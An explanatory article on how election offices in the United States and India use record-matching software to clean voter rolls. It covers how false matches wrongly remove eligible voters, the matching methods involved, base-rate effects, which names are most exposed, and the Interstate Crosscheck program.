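# Automated record-matching in voter roll cleanup and wrongful removal of voters

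## Why voter rolls are cleaned and how a match can remove a voter

A voter roll, called an electoral roll in India, is the official list of people registered to vote in a place. Election offices use it to determine who may vote, which contests appear on each ballot and where to send postal ballots. People move, die, marry and come of age, so the offices must keep adding, correcting and removing entries, which is called list maintenance. Much of this work now relies on record matching, in which software compares the roll with itself, another roll or another database, such as a register of deaths, to determine whether two entries describe the same person. If the software matches an eligible voter to someone else's death or conviction record, that voter can be removed from the roll through no fault of their own. The United States and India both use record matching on rolls with hundreds of millions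 of names.

### How a roll goes out of date

American voter rolls held 211 million active voters in 2024, and election offices processed 103 million registration transactions, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025). Much of the inaccuracy in the rolls comes from people moving. Americans register at their home address, which determines their voting districts. About 28.2 million people, 8.7% of the population, moved in 2022, according to *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025). Few movers tell the election office they have left. Voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6% of removals between 2022 and 2024, and in a 2008 survey one voter in four wrongly believed that a registration updates itself after a move. The best available estimate, now somewhat dated, is that about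 10% of voters are not registered at their current address.

When voters move, their old entry stays on the roll, and they get a second one when they register again. Election offices learn of deaths only through other agencies, and sometimes they aren't told. Justin Riemer worked at Virginia's State Board of Elections and now runs a group that campaigns for stricter list maintenance. At the Committee on House Administration's *Clean Rolls, Secure Elections* (2025) hearing, he said that when officials compared Virginia's roll with the complete Social Security death file, they found 10,000 dead people still registered whom their predecessors should have caught.

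Rolls also contain duplicate and incomplete records. Many registration systems check for duplicates by name, birth date or driver's licence number when a clerk enters a new voter. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Best Practices* guide to list maintenance says duplicates get through because of typing errors, changed names or too few details to compare. At the House hearing, J. Christian Adams, whose Public Interest Legal Foundation sues election officials over their rolls, showed the committee the records of one man in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with six active registrations. Some older entries have no real birth date because certain states did not use to ask for one, and offices later entered a placeholder such as 1 January 1900.

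India's first rolls under universal suffrage, prepared for its first general election, carried about 17.3 crore (173 million) names. Officials then had to delete a large number of women's entries in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Rajasthan and elsewhere because enumerators had listed the women as somebody's wife or mother. The Election Commission of India's *Manual on Electoral Rolls* (2023), which recounts this history, also distinguishes voters who are temporarily away, who keep their entries, from "shifted" voters, who have left with no possibility of coming back and should lose theirs. Any cleanup has to respect this distinction, but an address database does not record whether a voter will return.

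A voter roll can keep entries that should have been removed or lose eligible voters. In its *General Election* publication, the Election Commission of India (ECI) gives as its priority that no eligible citizen should be left off the roll and that the roll should, as far as possible, contain no duplicate or ineligible entries.

### Who keeps the rolls

In the United States, states and their counties or towns clean the voter rolls. The MIT Election Lab reports from a 2022 federal survey that only local officials add and remove names in 35 states, while state and local offices share the job in 13 more. Between 2020 and 2022, officials across the country removed 8.5% of all registered voters, more than half because they had died or moved out of the jurisdiction.

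The National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA), found in the U.S. Code's *Title 52—Voting and Elections*, is one of two federal laws that govern how states clean their voter rolls. Under the Act, a state may remove registered voters only if they ask to be removed, if state law provides for removal after a criminal conviction or a finding of mental incapacity, or if they have died or moved. Each state must run a program that makes "a reasonable effort" to remove voters who have died or moved, but it may not remove a voter simply for failing to vote. The Act requires a mailed notice to suspected movers and bars systematic removal programs in the 90 days before a federal election, known as the quiet period. Wang (2026) reports in *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* that Republicans want the courts to reinterpret the quiet period. Six states are exempt from the Act. North Dakota has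 no voter registration, and Idaho, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Wisconsin and Wyoming already let people register at the polls when the Act took effect.

The second law, the Help America Vote Act of 2002, required every state to replace local files with one computerised statewide list, give each voter a unique number, and check new applications against driver's licence or Social Security records. State officials then began comparing their statewide lists with one another. There is still no nationwide voter number, which causes much of the trouble with matching between states.

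India's arrangement is more centralised. The ECI, a national body, directs the work under the Representation of the People Act 1950. In each constituency, an electoral registration officer, a state official designated by the ECI, has legal charge of the roll. The officer can delete a name when someone files the form for it, or on their own initiative after checking the facts. The ECI decided to computerise the rolls in 1997. Since 2006 it has also had booth-level officers, local public employees who go from house to house to check who still lives there. They usually vote in the polling area they look after. Because the ECI directs the work nationally, it can order a fresh check of a whole state's voters, as it did in Bihar in June 2025.

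### From a record to a removal

In every country, a removal that starts with matching goes through the same stages. Software compares records and flags the entries of voters who may be ineligible. Then an official acts on the flag, or a default rule applies. The voter finds out in time to object, too late, or never.

The records come mostly from agencies that collect them for other purposes. American election offices get records of deaths from health departments and the Social Security Administration, of convictions from courts and prisons, and of moves from the Postal Service. Morse and colleagues note that the Postal Service built its change-of-address list to forward mail, and that the form does not warn people that filing it may affect their voter registration. Someone who forwards mail for a few months can look exactly like someone who has moved permanently.

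The fourth stage, the response to a flag, has the most influence on whether a voter is removed. An official may check the file or write to the voter, or a rule may turn the flag into a removal without further review. For suspected movers in the United States, Swift and Loving describe a process that begins when an official receives information suggesting a move. The office sends the voter a card, and the state may cancel the registration if the voter neither returns it nor votes by the end of the second federal general election after the notice. The 2024 federal survey counted 40 million such notices, and Riemer told the House committee that nearly 70% of those mailed to non-resident voters never come back. A card may go unreturned because the voter moved, or because a voter who still lives there took it for junk mail. The waiting period is meant to distinguish these cases, but it does so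 only if the voter who hasn't moved votes in the meantime.

Mary Kay Heling, a retired teacher and former school board member from Raleigh, North Carolina, described her experience of the last stage at the same hearing. She registered in 2016 with her name and the last four digits of her Social Security number, and voted regularly for eight years. After the 2024 election, a postcard told her that her registration might be incomplete. She scanned the code on it, searched a website for over an hour and found nothing. Weeks later, she found her name on a better site. Staff at the elections board then told her, for the first time, that there was a problem with her name and the four digits, possibly a clerical error. A losing candidate for the state supreme court had challenged her ballot along with many others. Her ballot was eventually counted, and she re-registered with her driver's licence.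 She then learned that a federal lawsuit had put more than 200,000 registrations in the state back in question, apparently including hers. She was never removed, but she had to track down the problem herself, which took time and persistence that other voters may not have.

### The terms, in one invented town

Suppose a town has 10,000 names on its roll, and 200 of those people have died or moved away. The base rate, or share of the roll that is ineligible before any check, is 2%. Software compares the roll with death records and other towns' rolls and flags 150 entries, of which 120 belong to people who have died or moved away. The precision of the check, or share of flagged voters who are ineligible, is 120 out of 150, or 80%.

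The other 30 are eligible. One is Anna Brown, whom the software paired with a different Anna Brown, born on the same day, who died in the next county. This is a false match, which treats two people as one. Another is Tom Reed. The software matched him to his own record, but the record was misleading because he had only redirected his post to his daughter's house for a winter. The software also failed to flag 80 entries that should have been removed. One of them belongs to Catherine Hill. Her death was recorded under her married name, but the roll has her maiden name. This is a missed match, which treats one person's two records as belonging to different people.

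If the office removes all 150 flagged voters, it makes 30 wrongful removals. A removal is wrongful if the voter was eligible, even if they later get back on the roll. If a clerk first calls every flagged voter and clears 25 of the 30 eligible ones, the wrongful removals drop to five, although the software is no more precise. Flags and removals therefore have to be counted separately, but reports of voters "purged" or "identified" often don't distinguish between them.

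Precision also depends heavily on how rare the type of ineligibility is. Suppose the same town checks for another type, which applies to only 10 people on the roll. If the software again catches 60% of them and mistakenly flags 30 eligible voters, only six of its 36 flags are right, or one in six. This matters for citizenship checks in particular because audits have found very few non-citizens on American rolls, as Morse and colleagues note.

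### The case for cleaning and the case for caution

Election offices that keep their voter lists current spend less on printing and postage. According to the MIT Election Lab, voters also wait less, and officials handle fewer provisional ballots, which they set aside until they can confirm that the voter is eligible.

The dispute is over fraud and what the law requires. Bryan Steil, the Republican who chaired the House hearing, cited California, which mails a ballot to every registered voter. An outdated entry there can send a valid ballot to the wrong person, and it would be hard to tell afterwards that this person had used it. Adams complained that courts have made the "reasonable effort" duty meaningless. He said Michigan had more than 25,000 dead people on its active rolls, yet a federal appeals court ruled against his side because the Act required only "a rational and sensible attempt"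 to remove them. Riemer objected that the Act requires too little cleaning and obstructs further cleaning. In a presidential year, a state with three federal elections can lose up to 270 days to the 90-day rule. These are serious complaints about administration but weaker evidence of fraud, since the Michigan and Virginia figures count entries on the rolls, whether or not anyone voted in those names.

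Those who urge caution mostly accept that rolls need upkeep, as Joseph Morelle, the committee's senior Democrat, did at the hearing. He opposed mass removals based on poor evidence shortly before elections, and cited Texas, where he said local officials repeatedly found that the state had targeted citizens. An earlier Texas case shows how that can happen. In 2012, according to the MIT Election Lab, the state targeted voters it presumed dead on the basis of "weak matches", for which sharing a birth date and the last four Social Security digits with a dead person could be enough. *The Trump Administration’s Flawed List-Matching Practices Could Disenfranchise Voters* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made a similar charge against federal list-matching before that year's midterm elections, calling the effort rushed and probably illegal. In India, the Association for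 Democratic Reforms (2025), an election watchdog, petitioned the Supreme Court to set aside the Bihar order, arguing that it breached the 1950 Act and the Constitution, including its guarantee of adult suffrage.

Morse and colleagues think the two camps are arguing over a trade-off that good policy can largely avoid. For example, if election offices filled in missing Social Security numbers from driver's licence files, they would make fewer false matches and miss fewer true ones. That seems right about better data. But with the data an office has today, a looser matching rule will catch more people who have died or moved and also wrongly match more voters like Anna Brown, so someone has to decide how loose the rule should be.

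How far cleanup should go depends a good deal on how easily a wrongly removed voter can get back on the rolls. Riemer argued that same-day registration and provisional ballots have made the 90-day rule less necessary, because a voter can now sort out a mistake at the polling place. He has a point about voters who show up in person with the right papers in a state that offers both. But a voter waiting at home for a mail ballot first learns of the mistake when the ballot fails to arrive.

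## How matching software decides that two records are one person

Voter rolls, death files and conviction records mostly lack a shared, reliable number for each person, so matching software has to compare names, birth dates, addresses and sex. These details can change, be misspelled, or be the same for different people. Most matching programs first clean the fields, then choose which pairs of records to compare, measure how similar the records in each pair are, and decide which pairs belong to one person.

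### Cleaning the fields and choosing the pairs

In 2011 Texas passed a law requiring voters to show photo identification, and the lawsuits over it depended partly on how many voters had none. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2017), in *ADGN*, describe how they estimated that number for the federal government by comparing the state's 13.5 million voter records with files of driver's licences, passports and other documents. They first put every name into capitals and removed apostrophes, hyphens and spaces, so that O'Conner became OCONNER and De La Rosa became DELAROSA. From each address they kept only the street number and five-digit ZIP code, because offices write street names differently, such as "First Street" and "1st St". They also counted how often each value occurred, because a birthday that appears far too often, such as 11 November 1111, is usually a placeholder entered by a clerk.

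Cleaning also discards information. Ansolabehere and Hersh removed endings such as Jr and III because offices record them inconsistently. That helps match a man's records when his licence includes the Jr and his registration doesn't, but it also makes a father and son with the same name and address look identical except for their birth dates.

Large voter files can also produce too many possible pairs to compare. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2019), in *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, matched two national voter files of more than 160 million records each. These make more than 25 quadrillion possible pairs, which no computer cluster available to them could compare in full. They used a shortcut called blocking to reduce the number. They worked within each state and then between each pair of states, and compared only voters of the same sex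 whose first names were close together in the alphabet.

Blocking saves time but misses some matches. If the program blocks on sex and a clerk enters the wrong sex for a voter, her two records land in different blocks and are never compared. Blocking on surname likewise separates a woman's records from before and after she married, if she changed her name. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, reduced this risk by comparing any two records that shared at least one of five keys, such as surname with first initial, or first name with surname initial. As a result, nearly every voter's two records were compared.

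### Comparing names, dates and numbers

An exact comparison treats MARTINEZ and MARTINES as different names, as different as MARTINEZ and SMITH. Most programs therefore score names for similarity, often with a measure called Jaro-Winkler, whose formula Enamorado, Fifield and Imai (2018), in *Online Supplementary Information*, set out. Let c be the number of letters that two names have in common in roughly the same positions, and t the number of swaps that would put those letters in the same order. The basic score is

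Matching software can score how similar two names are with the Jaro formula, J = ⅓ × (c ÷ length of name A + c ÷ length of name B + (c − t) ÷ c), where c is the number of characters that match at nearby positions in both names and t is half the number of those characters that appear in a different order. If no characters match, the score is 0.

Names that begin with the same letters then get a higher score. The final score is usually J + 0.1 × ℓ × (1 − J), where J is the Jaro score and ℓ is the number of identical opening letters, up to four. It ranges from 0 for names with no matching letters to 1 for identical names.

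The score measures only spelling. Dasanaike notes that "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97 although they almost certainly belong to different people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50. Spelling variants of names from outside English can also score low. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" have six of their eight letters in common in the same places, so J is 0.833, and the single shared opening letter raises the score to 0.85. By default, fastLink, a popular free program by Enamorado and colleagues, counts names as identical above 0.94 and as similar above 0.88, so it treats Robert and Roberta as the same name and Mohammed and Muhammad as different names.

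Spelling similarity is less useful for dates and numbers, since the birth years 1957 and 1975 use the same digits but are 18 years apart. Programs usually check whether the values are equal, sometimes comparing day, month and year separately so that one error doesn't make the whole date a mismatch. Many researchers count a blank field as a disagreement, which lowers the score of any pair with an incomplete record. Enamorado and colleagues score the pair on the remaining fields, and in their simulations this produced fewer false matches and fewer missed matches.

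### Fixed rules

The simplest method is a fixed rule that treats two records as the same person if certain fields agree exactly. Ansolabehere and Hersh tried one such rule on Texas, requiring the same name, address and birth date. This left 1.9 million of the state's roughly 13 million voters without a match in the licence file. One of them was Phil Gramm, a US senator, who had registered under that name but whose licence read W. Phillip Gramm.

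Their main method, named ADGN after address, date of birth, gender and name, runs several rules in turn. Each rule joins three or four of these into one key. John Smith, a man born on 1 January 1960 who lives at 100 Main Street in ZIP code 78610, becomes JOHNSMITH00101196010078610. The program looks for that string in the licence file. It then tries shorter keys that leave out the address, the gender or the name, and accepts a match on any of them. A woman who has changed her surname still matches on address, birth date and gender. The single rule had left three times as many voters unmatched.

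About half of the voter records also contained a full nine-digit Social Security number, which Ansolabehere and Hersh used to check ADGN's matches. Of the 5.4 million voters whose number appeared in the licence file, ADGN found 97.5% without using the number. Of the voters ADGN matched, 2.2% had no match by Social Security number. Ansolabehere and Hersh treat this as the highest plausible rate of false matches, since some of the Social Security numbers are wrong. They also report a false negative rate of about 10%, which is the share of voters left unmatched by ADGN whose Social Security number did lead to a licence. This is compatible with the 97.5%, which is a share of all voters whose number appeared in the licence file.

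These results are good, but Ansolabehere and Hersh were estimating the share of voters who lacked identification, and in a total, a false match can offset a missed one. They point out that finding a particular person's record may require accepting many more missed matches to avoid false ones. The same applies to removing a voter, which is a decision about a particular person. The key without a name is risky for this purpose because it would also match twin sisters who live together.

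### Weighing the evidence

A fixed rule counts every field in it equally, although some are much stronger evidence than others. Half of all voters share a given voter's sex, while very few share a given birth date. In *A Theory of Record Linkage* (1969), the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out how much each field should count. Their method still underlies fastLink and most of its rivals, and it needs two probabilities for every field:

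- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It falls short of 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors.
- u is the probability that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, which is to say by coincidence.

When a field agrees, the pair gains log2(m/u) points. When it disagrees, the pair gains log2((1−m)/(1−u)), which is a negative number as long as m is larger than u. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the two records describe one person. With invented but plausible values of m and u, the weights come out like this:

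| Field | m | u | Points if it agrees | Points if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.89 | −4.32 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | +7.49 | −3.31 |
| Full birth date | 0.97 | 1 in 21,915 | +14.38 | −5.06 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +0.99 | −5.64 |
| ZIP code | 0.80 | 0.01 | +6.32 | −2.31 |

The u for birth date assumes that voters' births are spread evenly over the 21,915 days in 60 years. Agreement on sex adds almost nothing to the match score, but disagreement lowers it a lot because clerks rarely record sex incorrectly.

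In the invented town, the software confused the voter Anna Brown with a dead woman of the same name. Anna's registration and the other woman's death record agree on surname, first name, birth date and sex, but disagree on ZIP code because the other woman lived in the next county. The pair scores 9.89 + 7.49 + 14.38 + 0.99 − 2.31, or about 30.4. Catherine Hill has died, but her death record is under a married name that the roll doesn't contain. If the ZIP code on that record matches her registration, her pair scores −4.32 + 7.49 + 14.38 + 0.99 + 6.32, or about 24.9. The wrong match scores more than five points higher than the right one, so any cut-off that accepts Catherine's pair also accepts Anna's.

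*Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (McVeigh, Spahn and Murray, 2019) summarises Fellegi and Sunter's rule, which uses two cut-offs. A pair of records that scores above the upper cut-off is a match, a pair that scores below the lower one is not, and a person reviews everything in between. The cut-offs follow from how many false and missed matches the user will tolerate, and Fellegi and Sunter proved that for any such limits their procedure leaves the fewest possible pairs for human review. The limits an office chooses depend on how it weighs a wrongful removal against an outdated entry. If it sets both cut-offs at the same score, perhaps to save money, no pairs go to human review.

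The meaning of a score also depends on how many pairs the program compared. Suppose the town compares its 10,000 voters with 5,000 death records, and 100 of the resulting 50 million pairs are genuine. Before the program looks at any field, the odds that a given pair is genuine are about one in 500,000. A score of 30.4 multiplies those odds by about 1.45 billion, so the odds that Anna's pair is a match become roughly 2,900 to one. If two large states compare files of 10 million people each, with 100,000 people in common, they make 100 trillion pairs, of which one in a billion is genuine. The same score of 30.4 then gives odds of about 1.5 to one, little better than a coin toss.

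The weight for agreeing on a name should also depend on how common the name is. Ansolabehere and Hersh counted 73,971 Smiths among 7.9 million Texas voters, just under 1%. With an m of 0.95, agreeing on Smith is worth 6.7 points, compared with 9.9 for the average surname in the table and nearly 20 for a surname that only eight Texans have. Software that gives every surname the same weight therefore overstates the evidence that two records with a common surname belong to one person. Enamorado and colleagues offer a similar correction for first names, using frequencies from the census or from the files themselves.

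The method makes two assumptions that fit voter rolls poorly. The first is that fields agree or disagree independently of each other, because adding up the points is correct only if they do. Members of a family share a surname and a ZIP code for the same reason, so agreement on both is worth less than the sum of their points. The second is that the files contain plenty of genuine matches, which are needed to estimate m and u. Nobody knows these values in advance, so software usually starts with a guess, calculates how likely each pair is to match, recalculates m and u from those likelihoods, and repeats until the values settle. This requires no hand-checked examples.

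### How well it works on voter files

Enamorado and colleagues first tested fastLink on records whose true matches they knew. They took the records of 341,160 women from California's 2006 voter file, drew overlapping samples of 100,000, deleted some of the details and garbled others. fastLink missed fewer than 5% of the true matches in every case in their main comparison, while exact matching and ADGN missed far more. When only a fifth of the people in one sample were also in the other, fastLink made more errors and underestimated how many of its matches were false. Comparing only women born within a year of each other reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

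The next match compared two whole national voter files, from 2014 and 2015. Counting a pair as a match when its estimated probability was at least 0.85, fastLink matched 93.7% of voters, compared with 66.2% for exact matching. It estimated that 0.10% of its matches were false and that it had missed 3.6% of the true ones. With 129.7 million matches, a 0.10% error rate means about 130,000 pairs of different people. The results for people who had moved between states were much less stable than the overall figures suggest. Lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.75 more than tripled the number of cross-state matches, from 2.6 million to 8.2 million, and raised the estimated share of false matches tenfold.

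fastLink calculated those error rates from its own match probabilities, so they are only as good as the model. McVeigh and colleagues had people check. They matched voter lists for one California county from 1932 and 1936, which a computer had read from scanned print and which gave no birth dates. A person then examined 800 of the resulting pairs without knowing which program had made them. Setting aside the pairs that nobody could settle, 27% of fastLink's matches were false, and among people who had changed address the figure was 46%. A rival model of their own, which allowed each record only one partner throughout, got 11% wrong overall. McVeigh and colleagues had a method to promote, but they had registered the design of the test in advance and the checker worked blind. Every fastLink match in this test had an estimated probability of at least 0.9, which ought to have meant no more than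 one false match in ten.

The county's lists were poor data, and no election office would match old printed lists today. But an office still can't rely on the software's own error estimates to learn how many of its flags are wrong, so it has to check a sample of them.

### Newer methods and language models

Dasanaike ran the most recent test on a modern voter file. Each program had to find North Carolina voters who had changed address between 2023 and 2025 among a million voters in the 2025 file, using only name and birth year. Dasanaike checked the matches against the state's permanent voter numbers. In one version of the test, Dasanaike deleted the correct record for one voter in five to see whether the programs would wrongly match those voters to someone else.

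| Method | How it decides | Precision | Share of true matches found | Absent voters linked to somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink | Fellegi-Sunter weights | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.8% |
| Splink | Fellegi-Sunter weights | 97.3% | 93.4% | 8.8% |
| Jaro-Winkler | Spelling similarity alone | 98.0% | 93.9% | 4.5% |
| fuzzylink | Learns from pairs that GPT-5.2 has labelled | 99.6% | 94.4% | 1.0% |
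| EnsembleLink | Several smaller language models with spelling scores | 97.9% | 94.4% | 6.5% |

On clean records, the expensive methods gain little. All five find between 92% and 94% of the voters, and plain spelling similarity is within a few points of a frontier language model, even though the language model had the advantage of labelling pairs from the test file. The last column matters most for cleaning a roll, because when an office compares its voters with a list of deaths or convictions, nearly everyone on the roll is absent from the list. A program that links even 1% of absent people to a stranger will flag a great many eligible voters. Full birth dates would sharply reduce the rate of false links, since Dasanaike gave the programs only the year.

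Dasanaike chose the cut-offs for those figures using a sample of voters whose true matches were known. An office without such a sample would have to guess the cut-off. When EnsembleLink used a standard cut-off of 0.5, its combined score for precision and matches found fell by about seven points, because it linked too many voters who had no true match. Dasanaike also had to correct three faults in the current release of fastLink, one of which could attach probabilities to the wrong level of agreement. The faults don't affect the results on many files, but when they do, a user could not easily tell.

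Language models can also make more false matches as the file on a person or firm grows. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked six openly available models whether a new record belonged to a French company, and varied only how many of the company's existing records the models could see. When the models saw sixteen records instead of one, they accepted records from different companies with similar names 13.5 to 32.3 percentage points more often. After one wrong merger, the models were also more likely to accept other records from the wrongly added company. The effect did not appear in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a full address already identified each company. The study covers firms, but a voter roll updated every month also builds up records this way, and many voters' names are less distinctive than a company's.

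### Chance matches and the birthday problem

In the Texas voter file, Ansolabehere and Hersh found that first and last name uniquely identified only about half of voters, and that adding birth date raised this to 99.6%. The remaining 0.4% of 7.9 million is more than 31,000 records, though some of these will belong to voters who are registered twice.

The birthday problem explains why there are so many coincidental matches. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs and any pair could match. Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt applied this idea to voter records in *Seeing Double Voting* (2008). They examined a claim that people had voted twice, which was based on records with the same name and birth date, and asked how many such pairs one should expect by chance from different people.

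A group of 500 people with the same first and last name contains 124,750 possible pairs (500 × 499 ÷ 2). If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, any one pair has a 1 in 21,915 chance of sharing a date, so about six pairs of different people will match on first name, last name and full date of birth. Doubling the group to 1,000 people roughly quadruples the number of pairs and raises the expected number of matches to about 23. Coincidental matches therefore increase much faster than the size of the roll, and comparing several states' rolls at once produces far more of them than checking each state alone.

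McDonald and Levitt assumed that birthdays are spread evenly through the year, but hospitals deliver fewer babies at weekends, and some names are more common in certain seasons and years. Girls called June, for example, are often born in June. Mechanism Design for Social Good's *Civic Participation II* (2018) gives figures from a talk by the researcher Sharad Goel. In the national voting records for one election, about 800,000 pairs agreed on first name, last name and birth date. Subtracting the coincidences expected if birthdays were evenly spread left 29,000. Allowing for weekends reduced this to 26,000, and allowing for the seasons and years in which names are common reduced it to 21,000, so more than 97% of the raw matches were coincidences. Using this kind of analysis, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimate in *One Person, One Vote* that at most about one voter in 4,000 voted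 twice in 2012.

### Whose names produce more errors

When an election office compares the roll with records of deaths or convictions, a match counts against the voter, so a false match can harm someone who is eligible. Common names and standard birth dates cause false matches. When the office looks for the voter in a licence or citizenship file as confirmation, the lack of a match counts against the voter, so the harm comes from missed matches. Changes of name, spelling or alphabet mostly cause this second kind of error.

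The most common full name in the Texas file was Maria Garcia, with 1,914 voters. If their birth dates were evenly spread, about 84 pairs of them would share one. Smith was the most common surname, but no first name combined with Smith was as common as Maria Garcia. Hispanic voters named Garcia are therefore at greater risk of a false match than the frequency of their surname suggests. The same is true in any community where a few names cover many people, such as Vietnamese Americans named Nguyen or Sikhs named Singh and Kaur. A middle initial greatly reduces the risk. Only 296 voters were listed as Maria D. Garcia, and on the same assumption about two pairs of them would share a birth date.

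Placeholder birth dates make it harder to tell apart people who share a name. In the Texas file, 5,196 voters had the date 1 January 1900, while the most common real-looking date, 30 August 1960, belonged to 652. Two people with the same name and the 1900 date agree on everything a simple rule checks, though the file contains no information about when either was born. A placeholder day with a realistic year also produces false matches. Suppose 25 of the 500 people with one name are recorded as born on 1 January because nobody knew the day, and their birth years are spread evenly over 60 years. These 25 people form 300 pairs, about five of which share a year and so a full date. The expected number of pairs with matching dates among all 500 people rises from about six to about eleven, although only one person in twenty has a placeholder. This risk falls on people from places where few parents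 registered births, including many refugees and older migrants, because their official papers often give 1 January as their birthday.

Transliteration, the writing of a name in another alphabet, gives one person several correct spellings. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) notes that matching is often harder for minorities such as Hispanic people because offices record and compare names in ways geared to English. The problem is worst when two files use different scripts. In Dasanaike's test on names of people, places and organisations in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi, fastLink found only 4% of the correct English versions, while EnsembleLink, which uses language models, found about 70%. But EnsembleLink also carried a serious risk of false matches, because it still linked a third of the names to a wrong one when the right English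 name was missing from the list.

When a woman takes her husband's surname, her new record no longer matches her earlier ones on one of the strongest fields. How much this impairs matching depends on the other information in the files and how the program uses it. Dasanaike replaced the surnames in copies of North Carolina voter records and asked each program to find the originals. With half of the surnames replaced and every other field available, fastLink required agreement on all fields and found none of the altered voters. A maiden name kept as a middle name can help software find a match, but *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that only some women keep one. That study relied instead on North Carolina's voter files, which show the surname a woman held before the change. An office that has both surnames can compare each of them, as Ansolabehere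 and Hersh did with the parts of compound names, searching for a Ruth Bader Ginsberg as both Ruth Ginsberg and Ruth Bader.

Nicknames cause matching software relatively little trouble. In Dasanaike's simulation, both programs that use Fellegi-Sunter weights outperformed the language models by four to six points when Robert became Bob or Margaret became Peggy, because the other fields made up for the difference. A single mismatch matters little when a record has many other fields to compare, but it decides the result when the program has only a name and a birth date, or when a rule requires every field to agree.

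### Base rates

In the invented town, precision fell from 80% to one in six when the software was used to find a rarer kind of ineligibility. The same can happen to a much more accurate check on a state's roll. Suppose 2,000 of the 10 million voters on a roll are ineligible, a base rate of 0.02%, and a check catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1,900 voters and wrongly flags just under 10,000 of the 9,998,000 eligible ones, so only 16% of its roughly 11,900 flags are right.

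Overall accuracy is a useless measure here because almost every voter is an easy case. A vendor could truthfully advertise this check as 99.9% accurate, since it gives the right answer for 9,989,902 of the 10 million voters, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right for 99.98% of them.

Suppose a check flags 95% of the ineligible voters on a roll and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the roll's 10 million eligible voters. If the roll held 200,000 ineligible voters, 95% of the flags would be right. If it held only 2,000, the check would need a much lower error rate to be as accurate. Even if it wrongly flagged only one eligible voter in 10,000, it would flag about 1,000 eligible voters along with 1,900 ineligible ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong.

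Checking the flagged voters again removes most of the mistakes if the second check uses new information. Suppose staff obtained another document on each of the 11,900 flagged voters. If it correctly identified 95% of the ineligible people and wrongly identified 0.1% of the eligible ones as ineligible, for reasons unrelated to the first check's errors, staff would confirm about 1,800 ineligible voters and wrongly confirm only about ten eligible ones. Running another program on the same names and birth dates would not bring a similar improvement, because Anna Brown would still have the same name and birth date as the dead woman.

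## The Interstate Crosscheck program

The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck compared voter rolls across states by first name, last name and birth date. Joining was free, and at its height more than half of the states took part. In files of that size, many different people share all three details, so the program's lists of matches included pairs of unrelated people as well as voters who had moved. Researchers later obtained the lists sent to Iowa and worked out what would have happened if officials had cancelled registrations based on them.

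### What the states sent and what came back

Kris Kobach, the Republican secretary of state of Kansas and the main champion of Interstate Crosscheck, described the program to a presidential commission on elections. *Presentation by Kansas Secretary of State Kris W. Kobach* (Kobach, 2013) traces it to December 2005, when the chief election officials of Kansas, Nebraska, Missouri and Iowa agreed to compare their rolls to find duplicate registrations and possible double votes. When someone registers in a new state, the form asks for the old address so that the new election office can notify the old one. A duplicate remains if the voter leaves that line blank or either office fails to act.

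Each participating state exported its whole roll on 15 January. The file listed every voter's name, birth date, mailing address, voter number, registration date, the last four digits of their Social Security number, and whether they had voted in a recent election. States uploaded their files to a server in Arkansas. Kansas staff downloaded them, ran the comparison, posted the results in early February and deleted the other states' data. Iowa had run the comparison in the program's first few years.

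The program matched two records if the first name, last name and birth date were identical. The Advancement Project (2017), a civil rights group, noted that the lists also included the middle name, suffix and partial Social Security number, but the program did not use them for matching. Kobach showed the commission a sample "potential match" between a John Public in Colorado and a John Q. Public in Kansas, both born on 1 January 1975. The last four digits of their Social Security numbers also agreed, but the program would have paired them even if the digits had differed. The sample birthday is also a common placeholder.

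| Year | States | Records compared | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4 | about 9 million | not published |
| 2010 | 13 | 30.8 million | not published |
| 2012 | 15 | 45.2 million | about 698,000 |
| 2013 | 22 | 84.9 million | about 2.5 million |
| 2014 | 28 | over 100 million | not published |

The program's own totals were twice as high, 1,395,074 for 2012 and 5,033,206 for 2013, because they listed every pair once under each state. The 2014 record count comes from the Lawrence Journal-World's *Program run by Kobach checks voter registration records*. Between 2012 and 2013, the number of records grew by a factor of 1.9 and the number of pairs by a factor of 3.6. That is about what the birthday problem predicts for coincidental matches, but genuine duplicates also multiply as states join, because a person who has moved from Georgia to Florida shows up only if both states belong.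 Georgia and Florida were new in 2013 and shared 107,892 pairs, the most of any two members.

States decided for themselves what to do with the lists. According to Kobach, many mailed the confirmation card that federal law prescribes for suspected movers when they held the older registration. The program's participation guide also gave a quicker option, advising states to cancel the older registration if the last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched and the middle names were consistent. The guide warned, however, that "a significant number of apparent double votes are false positives".

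### How many people voted twice

In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith, Morse, Rothschild and Shirani-Mehr tried to count double votes in the 2012 presidential election. They used 126.4 million records of people who had voted, from a national voter file supplied by the data company TargetSmart. About three million pairs of these records had matching names and birth dates.

The researchers first removed records that they suspected had wrong birth dates. About 14% of voters were listed as born on the first of a month, when about 3% should have been, so many of these dates were evidently placeholders. In seven states, many voters also shared a name, birth date and address, and the researchers suspected that these were fathers and sons mistakenly recorded with the same birth date. Removing all these records left 104.2 million, which contained 763,133 matching pairs.

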